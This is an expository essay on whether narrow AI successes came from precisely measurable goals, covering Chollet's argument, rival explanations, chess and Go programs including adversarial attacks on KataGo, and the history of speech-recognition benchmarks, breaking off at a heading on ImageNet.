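# Do Narrow AI Successes Come from Measurable Narrow Goals?

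## The claim and what would count for or against it

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have pursued both narrow and general AI. A narrow AI system excels at a specific task, such as playing Go or transcribing speech. A general AI would be as flexible as a person, able to take up tasks nobody prepared it for. Through the 2010s, almost every success was in narrow AI, and researchers disagreed about why.

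In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet of Google wrote that if AI's only successes had been narrow ones, this was "perhaps" because researchers had managed to define their goal precisely and measure their progress towards it only within "a very narrow and grounded context". He concluded that the field needed precise, quantitative measures of general intelligence, above all of the human kind, to guide research. He hedged his explanation of the narrow successes with "if" and "perhaps", but a few pages later he stated flatly that performance measures drove the field's successes.

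The AI of November 2019 fitted the description well. OpenAI had trained its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of the team video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. Five also played a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet knew of no use outside board games for AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion board-game programs. In 2021, in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, still classed every leading application as narrow. The panel did think that language models, which learn by filling in missing words, were a promising route to something broader.

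### An explanation, a thesis about science and a piece of advice

Chollet's passage makes three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first, an explanation of the past, is that AI succeeded where researchers could measure success. The second, about science in general, is that definitions and benchmarks are among its strongest drivers. The third is a recommendation that researchers build a measure of general intelligence and aim at it.

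The explanation predates 2019. In 2016, Zachary Lipton argued in KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can’t (Yet) Touch* that machine learning did well on problems whose objectives were easy and uncontroversial to quantify, but had made little headway on personal assistants, conversation and medical decisions. He reasoned that nearly all machine learning is optimisation, which needs a single number, fixed in advance, whose increase amounts to success. For an image classifier, that number is the percentage of images it labels correctly. Nobody can write down such a number for a doctor, because that would mean deciding how many years of life are worth a limb and how much revenue should count against health. The answers vary from patient to patient, and human doctors weigh these things without ever stating how.

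Taken literally, the word "only" in Chollet's sentence makes measurement a necessary condition for success, so a single clear success without a measure would refute his claim. Because he did not say that a good measure is enough, a field that had an excellent measure but made no progress for decades would not refute the claim, but it would mean that the claim explains less.

His evidence for the thesis about science comes from AI itself, specifically the ImageNet contest in image recognition and the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle race run by a US defence research agency. He praises benchmarks as reproducible, cheap to run many times and the same for everybody. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this carries over to other sciences. AI researchers can train a system directly on the metric by which they judge it, but practical and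 ethical limits prevent medical researchers from iterating in that way. If so, even if benchmarks had always worked in AI, that would be weak evidence about science at large.

The advice does not follow from the explanation. Measures may have worked on narrow tasks because the tasks were narrow, in which case they cannot capture general intelligence. Researchers also had no agreed definition of intelligence to start from. Chollet recalls that when two dozen prominent psychologists defined it in 1986, their answers all differed somewhat, and that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions in 2007. He also documents how targets can distort research. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, the winning models often fit the contest so closely that nobody can deploy them on the real problem behind it. He replies that the field had been measuring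 the wrong thing. A test of how efficiently a system acquires new skills, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, should leave less room for such shortcuts. The advice therefore depends on whether anyone can build such a test and whether it stays informative once many well-funded teams are trying to beat it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

An objective function is the quantity that a training process or a research community is meant to raise or lower. For a driving school, it might be the share of pupils who pass their driving test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The driving test serves as a benchmark for pupils, because its set manoeuvres and mark sheet make it possible to compare pupils from different schools.

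A held-out test set consists of items that the system, and ideally its developers, do not see until scoring. The examiner's route in a driving test works the same way if neither the pupil nor the instructor knows it beforehand. If the instructor knows the route, he can rehearse every junction with the pupil, and a pass is then evidence of his foresight as much as of the pupil's driving. Chollet makes the same complaint about benchmarks that combine many tasks, since adding more tasks does not help if the developers know in advance what they are.

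Skill is how well someone or something performs one given task. General intelligence is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones not prepared for. A learner driver who parks perfectly in her own street has a skill, but she would need something more general to manage an unfamiliar van in a foreign city. Chollet describes a spectrum of generalisation, meaning good performance in situations that differ from those met before. At the low end, a system handles new instances of a familiar task, as when an image classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Further up, it handles a whole domain, including surprises its makers could not foresee. His examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. At the top, it handles entirely new kinds of task, and he knew of only biological examples of this.

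People often take skill as proof of intelligence, which is sound for humans but not for machines. Anyone who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks. A machine's developers can instead write the necessary knowledge into the program, or supply far more practice than any human could get through. Either way, the machine gains skill at that task without gaining any ability to handle others.

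Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become a worse guide to the goal once people optimise for the measure. A driving school that drills its pupils on the examiner's favourite roads will raise its pass rate without producing better drivers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written test on road signs may give the same pupil the same mark every time, yet measure memory and show little about how safely the pupil drives. A test can also start out valid and become less so as people train for it, and any target for general intelligence would face that danger.

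### The premise in 2026

"Only narrow successes" described AI in 2019, but it no longer does if "narrow" means one system for one task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes the conclusion of Stanford's AI Index for 2026 that frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, meet or exceed human performance on PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics and reasoning that combines text with images. These general-purpose models also write prose and software.

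By Chollet's stricter standard, the question is still open. The developers knew what kinds of questions the tests would contain, and the models had been trained on a great deal of related text. Chollet had already identified such training as a way to score well on many tasks without a general ability. The AI Index figures are evidence of broad skill, which is different from the capacity to learn something unforeseen.

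AI performance is still uneven, even within broad systems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes high competence and high error scattered across a range of tasks, and cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The measurability explanation can still apply, but it now has to explain why a single broad system is strong at some tasks and weak at others. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* attributes rapid but uneven progress partly to using the same metrics to judge systems and to improve them.

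*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tracks scores on many benchmarks over time, which allows a comparison within programming. Scores on short problems that automatic tests can check have often risen quickly towards the maximum. Work that requires understanding a large body of code, managing its environment and debugging for long periods remains substantially harder. Commercial demand and the supply of code are roughly the same for both, which favours measurability as the cause of the gap. But the open-ended work is also longer and more complicated, so difficulty alone could explain it.

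### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, treated clear goals and metrics as only one of eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. The others include large sets of examples, tolerance of error, a subject that does not change quickly, no need for physical dexterity, and no long chains of reasoning that rest on common sense or varied background knowledge. The condition about reasoning now looks the weakest, given how well models do on advanced science questions. Measurable tasks tend to have several of the other advantages at once, and four rivals to Chollet's explanation draw on them.

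In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira observed that the biggest successes in language technology were speech recognition and translation, although both are much harder than sorting documents by topic. They attributed these successes to plentiful data, because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes and so leave huge records of the behaviour that engineers want to automate. Classifying documents and labelling parts of speech are not routine tasks, so researchers had to pay skilled annotators to produce the data.

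Wissner-Gross (2016), in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, tried to quantify the idea by comparing dates for six celebrated advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. The breakthrough came on average about eighteen years after the publication of its key algorithm, but less than three years after its key dataset became available. The sample is small and selective, since he left out datasets that produced no breakthrough. Two of his six datasets, ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment, were also benchmarks, so researchers received the examples and the score together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If data explains the successes, progress should follow the arrival of examples even where nobody agrees on a score, and a well-scored task with few examples should stall. Board games pose the same problem, because an exact rule for winning produces the data.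 As Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note, a computer can simulate these games perfectly and so generate millions of labelled examples for itself.

**Intrinsic difficulty.** Some problems may simply be harder than others, however well progress on them can be measured. Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) lists predicting stock prices and hit songs among the tasks on which there has been essentially no progress. Both have unambiguous scores, and stock prices come with long records and an obvious reward. The article also mentions NP-complete problems, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a fast general method of finding one, and most experts believe none exists. If measurability were sufficient for success, such problems would be among the easiest targets. If difficulty is the explanation, they will stay hard until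 someone finds a new method, and perhaps forever. This explanation is circular if researchers call a task difficult only because nobody has done it yet, so they need independent grounds, such as the number of possible moves or the complexity of raw video.

**Commercial demand.** Companies work on what they can sell. Narayanan points to web search, where companies keep investing heavily because a better product is so valuable, and that research advances AI. If demand explains progress, we should see progress on lucrative tasks even when the results are hard to score, and neglect of tasks that are easy to score but that nobody will pay for. Demand also creates data, as with the translations Halevy and his colleagues had in mind, which exist because somebody needed them.

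**Moravec's paradox.** The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. His explanation was that evolution has refined the senses and muscles for far longer than abstract thought. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, develops this into a forecast, which he calls speculative, that machines will do best at tasks that are recent in evolutionary terms and rich in data. He expects early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, of software engineering, and of novels, music and digital art, with plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons much later. His forecast differs most from the measurability explanation on the arts, because there is no agreed score for a novel. It also differs on plumbing, which he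 expects to be automated late even though it is easy to check whether a pipe leaks.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and in tasks that are too hard for both. Among the tasks that remain, those that are easy for humans will be hard for machines, whether or not that is true of tasks in general. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, transformed it around 2012. Narayanan suggests that a lack of quick, accurate feedback on millions of attempted arguments may limit reasoning in open-ended fields like law. This is close to the measurability explanation and to the rule, popular among AI developers, that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the more trainable the task is.

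### Questions for each case

Nine cases bear on the explanation and the advice, and the same questions apply to each. Six are fields or training methods with a clear measure: chess and Go, speech and image recognition, protein structure prediction, next-word prediction, mathematics and code, and software engineering. Three are attempts to measure general intelligence: a mathematical formula, the ARC-AGI puzzles from Chollet's 2019 paper, and indexes that add up scores for separate abilities.

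- Was there a clear measure, and did the people working on the problem accept it?
- Did progress follow, and how soon?
- What else changed in the same years? Data, computing power, methods and money are the usual candidates.
- Did the result extend beyond what was measured, to other tasks or to the purpose for which people wanted the measure?

The strongest support for the explanation would be a case where a measure appeared, other conditions stayed much the same, and progress came within a few years. A case where an accepted measure had existed for a long time and progress began only after something else changed would count against it, and a success that no measure had guided would count against it more. The last question matters most for the advice. If a score for general intelligence rose while the systems remained poor at unfamiliar tasks, that would count against aiming at the score,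 even if it had helped attract researchers.

Narayanan's objection about selection also applies here. People find it hard to recognise a success they cannot score, so any list of AI's famous achievements will lean towards measurable tasks, even if measurement did not help produce those achievements. Timing is better evidence than a count of successes, and a measured task that stayed unsolved for decades can be more informative than another quick success.

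## Chess and Go: a precise goal reached without general intelligence

Few intellectual activities have a measure as good as the one in chess. The rules settle which moves are legal, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw that needs no judge. Players also have a rating scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which converts results into a number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the scale predicts that A will score on average

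E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Anyone who changes a chess program can play it against the old version a few hundred times and see whether the change helped. Go, in which two players surround territory with stones on a grid, has the same advantages once programmers write its rules out in full.

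### Why chess seemed to need general thought

One reason to study chess came from psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that his colleagues' experiments were excellent individually but did not add up to a theory of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena and 24 either-or questions they were studying, and doubted that thirty more years of the same work would help. One of his remedies was to explain all of a single complex task, and he suggested chess. Earlier studies had shown that human players use reasoning, search, perception and memory. He expected that they also needed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, including study from books.

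According to Chollet, the paper gave new momentum to efforts to build a champion chess program, and people assumed that such a program would need the abilities on this list. Newell himself promised less, answering the question of why he had picked chess with "Why not? Or pick another" and conceding that no single task is universal. He also wanted to know how people learn and play the game, and a program can win without showing how they do.

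Computer scientists expected chess to remain a hard problem for longer than it did. Drew McDermott recalled in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he had told his introductory AI class in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, a year before a computer beat the world champion.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue, a machine IBM built only to play chess, lost 4–2 to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Like other chess programs, it looked ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. There are soon too many sequences to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to score each position it has reached. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

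*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer with 30 processors directing 480 purpose-built chess chips. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the computer examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could typically follow every line for about six moves by each side, and it went further along forcing lines such as a series of checks.

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 patterns, ranging from a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. The team wrote and tuned most of them by hand. For example, a rook is worth more on a column that no pawn blocks. The team later changed this rule so that a pawn in a position to capture an enemy pawn only half blocked the rook, and they report that this change was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions,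 and a database of 700,000 games made the machine favour moves that strong players had chosen.

After the 1996 defeat, the team judged that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Many new patterns corrected mistakes from the lost match and from practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Measuring the machine by its results therefore did help, because it exposed faults that the engineers could fix. But programmers had had the same feedback throughout the fifty years of work on computer chess. The difference was the hardware. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same people, examined about 700,000 positions a second in 1988, when it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and Deep Blue was about 180 times faster.

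Winning is as clearly defined in Go as in chess, but Go programs were still weak in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361, so searching every possible sequence of moves in Go soon becomes infeasible. Computers beat the best Go players almost twenty years later, which suggests that difficulty decided the timing.

### McCarthy's complaint

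Chollet writes that after the match, researchers realised they had learned little, if anything, about human cognition. They knew how to build a chess program, and that knowledge carried over only to similar board games. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had blamed the contest itself within weeks of Kasparov's defeat. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he cited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their basic work. McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics in which everyone had bred flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

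He named three things that human players do and that programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but sometimes discarded good moves, so from about 1969 programmers relied on computing power to examine everything.
- People recognise that a move which failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this. Later programs dropped the idea and spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
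- People divide the board into regions, analyse each more or less separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the existing kind could no longer search deeply.

McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science. In 1997 he proposed keeping the tournaments but limiting the computing, for instance to one second a move on identical machines. He objected to what the contests scored rather than to scoring itself. If the prize had gone to the best play for a fixed amount of computing, programmers would have had a reason to keep the mechanisms whose loss he regretted. Chollet's proposal to score how efficiently a system learns is similar, although it limits a system's experience and built-in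 knowledge rather than its computing.

### From the general to the specific

Chollet concludes from the match that, although people learn chess with general abilities, there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Once a developer fixes the objective, engineers or a training algorithm will take every available shortcut to it. The shortcuts do no harm if people only want a machine that wins at chess, but they matter when people hope for something the score doesn't measure.

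Deep Blue fits this account well, since its skill came from grandmasters, engineers and fast chips. But the argument shows only that a chess champion can lack general abilities, not that every narrow objective has a shortcut or that training will always find one.

Programs that learn are a harder test, because people don't write the knowledge into them. Chollet uses a lookup table to illustrate how far practice alone can take a program. The table stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, gives the response stored for the most similar one. He argues that, given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising. He considered the deep learning systems of 2019 similar in kind.

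### AlphaZero: learning by playing itself

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go with the same algorithm. At its centre is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, which takes a position s and returns two things:

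(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for each legal move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps.

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations in simulation. At each point, as Silver and colleagues (2018) describe, it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers likely, and that have led to good positions so far. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they take the consequences of each move into account.
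2. **Self-play.** The program picks its moves from π for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. **Update.** The algorithm adjusts θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those that the search produced.

The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better games to learn from. The program starts by moving at random, and its only outside information about how well it plays is who won.

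DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after 30 hours. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* gives full training times of about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero played millions of games in that time. Scientific American reported that it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, and that it beat Elmo 91% of the time. By the Elo formula, the chess result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points, because most games were draws.

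AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue in that the same learning procedure worked for three games, with no handmade evaluation function for any of them. The trained programs were still as narrow as Deep Blue. DeepMind began each game with an untrained network, and a network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

Chollet's comparison to a lookup table oversimplifies what the network learned. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or at most about 2.9 billion positions, while Go has roughly 10^172. A table of that size couldn't cover the game, so the network must have learned patterns that apply to positions it had never seen. Players who tried to beat Go programs with moves that would normally lose have helped to show how widely those patterns apply.

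### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

KataGo, a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to exploit it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the weights.

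Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

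The adversary played Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone.

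These results show a limit of Elo ratings, which assume that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A is likely to beat B, and B is likely to beat C, then A should be even more likely to beat C. But here the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo could beat professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The rules still determine exactly who won each game, but a rating describes play against the usual opponents. In self-play, the only opponent is a copy of the program, which has the same weaknesses.

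KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer beat KataGo when KataGo searched even a little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

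Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and new adversaries broke them all.

KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that a new ring attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, and 27% when it examined 65,536. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions a move with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The developers added both attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions a move.

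For nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version, won 81% of games against it, even when it examined 512 positions a move.

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. The researchers also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, their project page, this program played just short of superhuman level, and the original ring attack still worked against it.

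The defences did make attacks require more computation, and more searching usually helped. Convolutional networks had been ruled out as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would correct its mistake. They point out that once the ring attack is explained to a novice, they can easily defend against it whatever the shape of the ring, whereas KataGo saw many examples and still failed when the shape changed.

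This supports Chollet's view that great skill can rest on limited generalisation, even within a single game that the program had every opportunity to learn. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody can train an adversary on thousands of games against a frozen copy of a human professional. Such training might reveal exploitable habits in people too. But amateurs can see and avoid the mistake that the ring attack exploits, so unequal testing alone does not explain the program's weakness.

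In 1997, McCarthy predicted that Go programs would need two of the abilities he found lacking in chess programs. He was right that they would have to concentrate on promising moves, as AlphaZero's search does. He also thought that dividing the board into regions was absolutely necessary, but nobody had to program this into AlphaZero. Its network may have learned something similar. If KataGo's network did, what it learned about separate groups of stones has a large gap.

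### Beyond board games

In 2019, Chollet pointed out that AlphaZero had no known use outside board games. Within five years, DeepMind had adapted AlphaZero's method to three other kinds of problem.

DeepMind built AlphaTensor (2022) to find faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in computer graphics and neural networks. It turned the problem into a game for one player. An array of numbers represents the multiplication problem, each move subtracts a simple array from it, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Each move adds one multiplication to the finished method, so fewer moves mean a faster method. For four-by-four matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, where the best known had used 49, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1.

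AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and scored them on correctness and speed. Some of its routines became part of a widely used C++ library. AlphaProof (2024) wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It combined AlphaZero's method with a language model and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean.

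Chollet's remark about applications is therefore out of date, but his argument still holds. Researchers trained a new system in each case, and nothing AlphaZero had learned about chess or Go helped with sorting numbers. They reused a procedure for learning and search, which applies generally to problems described in terms of exact states, permitted moves and a result that a computer can score. Researchers first had to work out that description for each new problem, and for matrix multiplication this took considerable mathematical insight.

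This pattern favours the measurability explanation more than the victories in chess and Go do, because a single method succeeded on very different subjects once each had an exact score. However, as with board games, the rules that supplied the score also made unlimited practice possible. Tasks like Chollet's example of a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen have a clear goal but lack the plentiful, accurate practice that AlphaZero relied on. Anyone can check whether there is coffee in the cup, but no computer can simulate millions of attempts in unfamiliar kitchens as exactly as it can simulate Go.

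## Speech and image recognition: progress through shared test sets

Chess and Go have rules that determine who has won, but to judge whether a program has transcribed a telephone call correctly, somebody has to write down what the callers said. Research groups can compare their programs only if they use the same recordings and count mistakes in the same way. American speech researchers began doing this routinely in the late 1980s, when the government made it a condition of funding. For about a decade before that, the government had funded hardly any speech research.

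### How the funding stopped and restarted

John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, did much to stop the funding. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation and advised the US government to spend only on realistic, fairly short-term goals. Three years later, in a much ruder letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?", he argued that no machine could type out general speech without an intelligence and a command of English close to a native speaker's. He also accused researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", because they would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody would learn anything definite from it.

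John McCarthy objected in 1969 that Pierce's charge of deceit was impossible to answer because Pierce gave no arguments for it. The linguist Mark Liberman blames Pierce's two documents for a gap in US funding for translation and speech recognition from 1975 to 1986. The documents did not take effect at once. DARPA, the defence research agency, funded a speech understanding programme until the mid-1970s, and its disappointment with the results probably contributed to the gap as well.

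Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding. Every team in his programmes worked with the same data and towards the same score, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did the scoring. This became known as the common task method. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, remembers that evaluation played no part in the field when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) even claims that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time Wayne's began, at least in America.

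Few people liked the idea at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce doubted that measurement would help a project they considered hopeless, and speech researchers resented the regular tests, which reminded some of them of primary school. An abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the method as a precaution against fraud that turned out to be a very good way of spreading technical knowledge.

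### Counting the wrong words

The score in speech recognition is the word error rate. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of faulty automatic subtitles, gives the standard definition:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

A person writes the correct transcript, which contains N words. S is the number of words the machine replaced with a different word (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), and I is the number it added (insertions).

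Suppose someone says "please send the signed form to my office before noon", and the machine writes "please send a signed form to office before the noon". It substituted "a" for "the", deleted "my" and inserted "the" before "noon". Three errors against ten spoken words give an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a machine can insert any number of extra words.

The definition gives every word equal weight, so losing the "not" from a doctor's instructions raises the error rate as much as losing an "um". But a computer can calculate the rate in seconds, and two laboratories that follow the same rules will get the same number.

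### How a shared score speeds up research

Suppose a team suspects that its program handles voices of different pitch badly, so it rescales each speaker's frequencies to allow for the length of the vocal tract. It then runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and compares their error rates. If the error rate does not fall, the team has lost perhaps a few days and can drop the idea without arguing about whose theory of speech is better.

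If the error rate does fall, the team publishes the result. Other groups can believe it because they know the recordings and the rules, and they add the same step to their own programs. This happened with vocal-tract rescaling. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists it among several techniques that researchers first developed on a standard set of telephone calls and then used everywhere. The next team starts from the improved program and looks for another gain. Most gains are small. Liberman jokes that a 1% change can be a reason to open the champagne, and has found that error rates tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data.

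Funders can also see error rates fall, and a programme manager can use that record to defend the next year's budget. The method changed researchers' habits too, and funding alone does not explain why. According to Liberman, researchers who had resisted two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups without DARPA money joined in because they valued taking part.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credits an extended form of this method with AI's recent progress as a whole. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he describes three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on a public challenge with a fixed score. Online services now make all three nearly effortless, so a researcher can repeat and modify another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho thinks fields with all three practices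 advance much faster than fields with only two. He also argues that without deep learning, other methods could have produced many of the same improvements. Over several decades, challenges had already used earlier techniques to bring face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to roughly human performance.

This is a stronger version of Chollet's explanation, but Donoho's own account contains a rival explanation, the growth in computing power. He estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared, with a further 1,000-fold gain from specialised chips and better ways of organising the work. Wayne's programmes also combined several possible causes. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) summarises a history by Liberman and Wayne that credits the common task method together with ambitious numerical targets, long-term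 funding, growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power. Because scoring and funding arrived together, we can't tell from the revival after 1986 what either would have done alone.

### Thirty years of telephone calls

Speech researchers took on harder and harder tasks, from small-vocabulary commands to newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and finally ordinary conversation. Conversation was much harder to recognise than read speech. *Learning string edit distance* reports that state-of-the-art error rates in the summer of 1996 were below 5% on read speech but above 45% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics.

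Switchboard became the standard test. The table combines the history Saon and colleagues compiled in 2015 with later records from Microsoft and IBM.

| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard-type calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A leading recogniser of the time | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
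| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

The 1995 and 2004 figures come from different recordings, so the table shows the trend more reliably than the exact size of each step. The error rate fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 6% a year from then until 2015, and about 17% a year over the next two years. The measure stayed much the same throughout, so something else must explain the changes in pace. Saon and colleagues point to deep neural networks, which began to replace older statistical models of sound around 2011, and to larger models trained on more data. By 2015, several laboratories could reach error rates of 12–14% with fairly simple systems, which was better than IBM's elaborate winning entry of 2004.

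IBM's team predicted in May 2015 that machines would match people at transcribing conversational speech within a decade. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had done so. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured human accuracy by adding the test recordings to the weekly workload of professional transcribers without telling them. The transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" and could find no data to support it.

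IBM then measured human error rates again. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers listen to each recording three or four times and a fourth check their work. The best of them had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and only 6.8% on the family calls in CallHome, where IBM's new system had an error rate of 10.3%. Whether machines had caught up with people therefore depended on how carefully the people transcribed.

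Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, judged that their 4.3% error rate had practically reached the test's limit. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of the words in similar calls.

### ImageNet and the break of 2012

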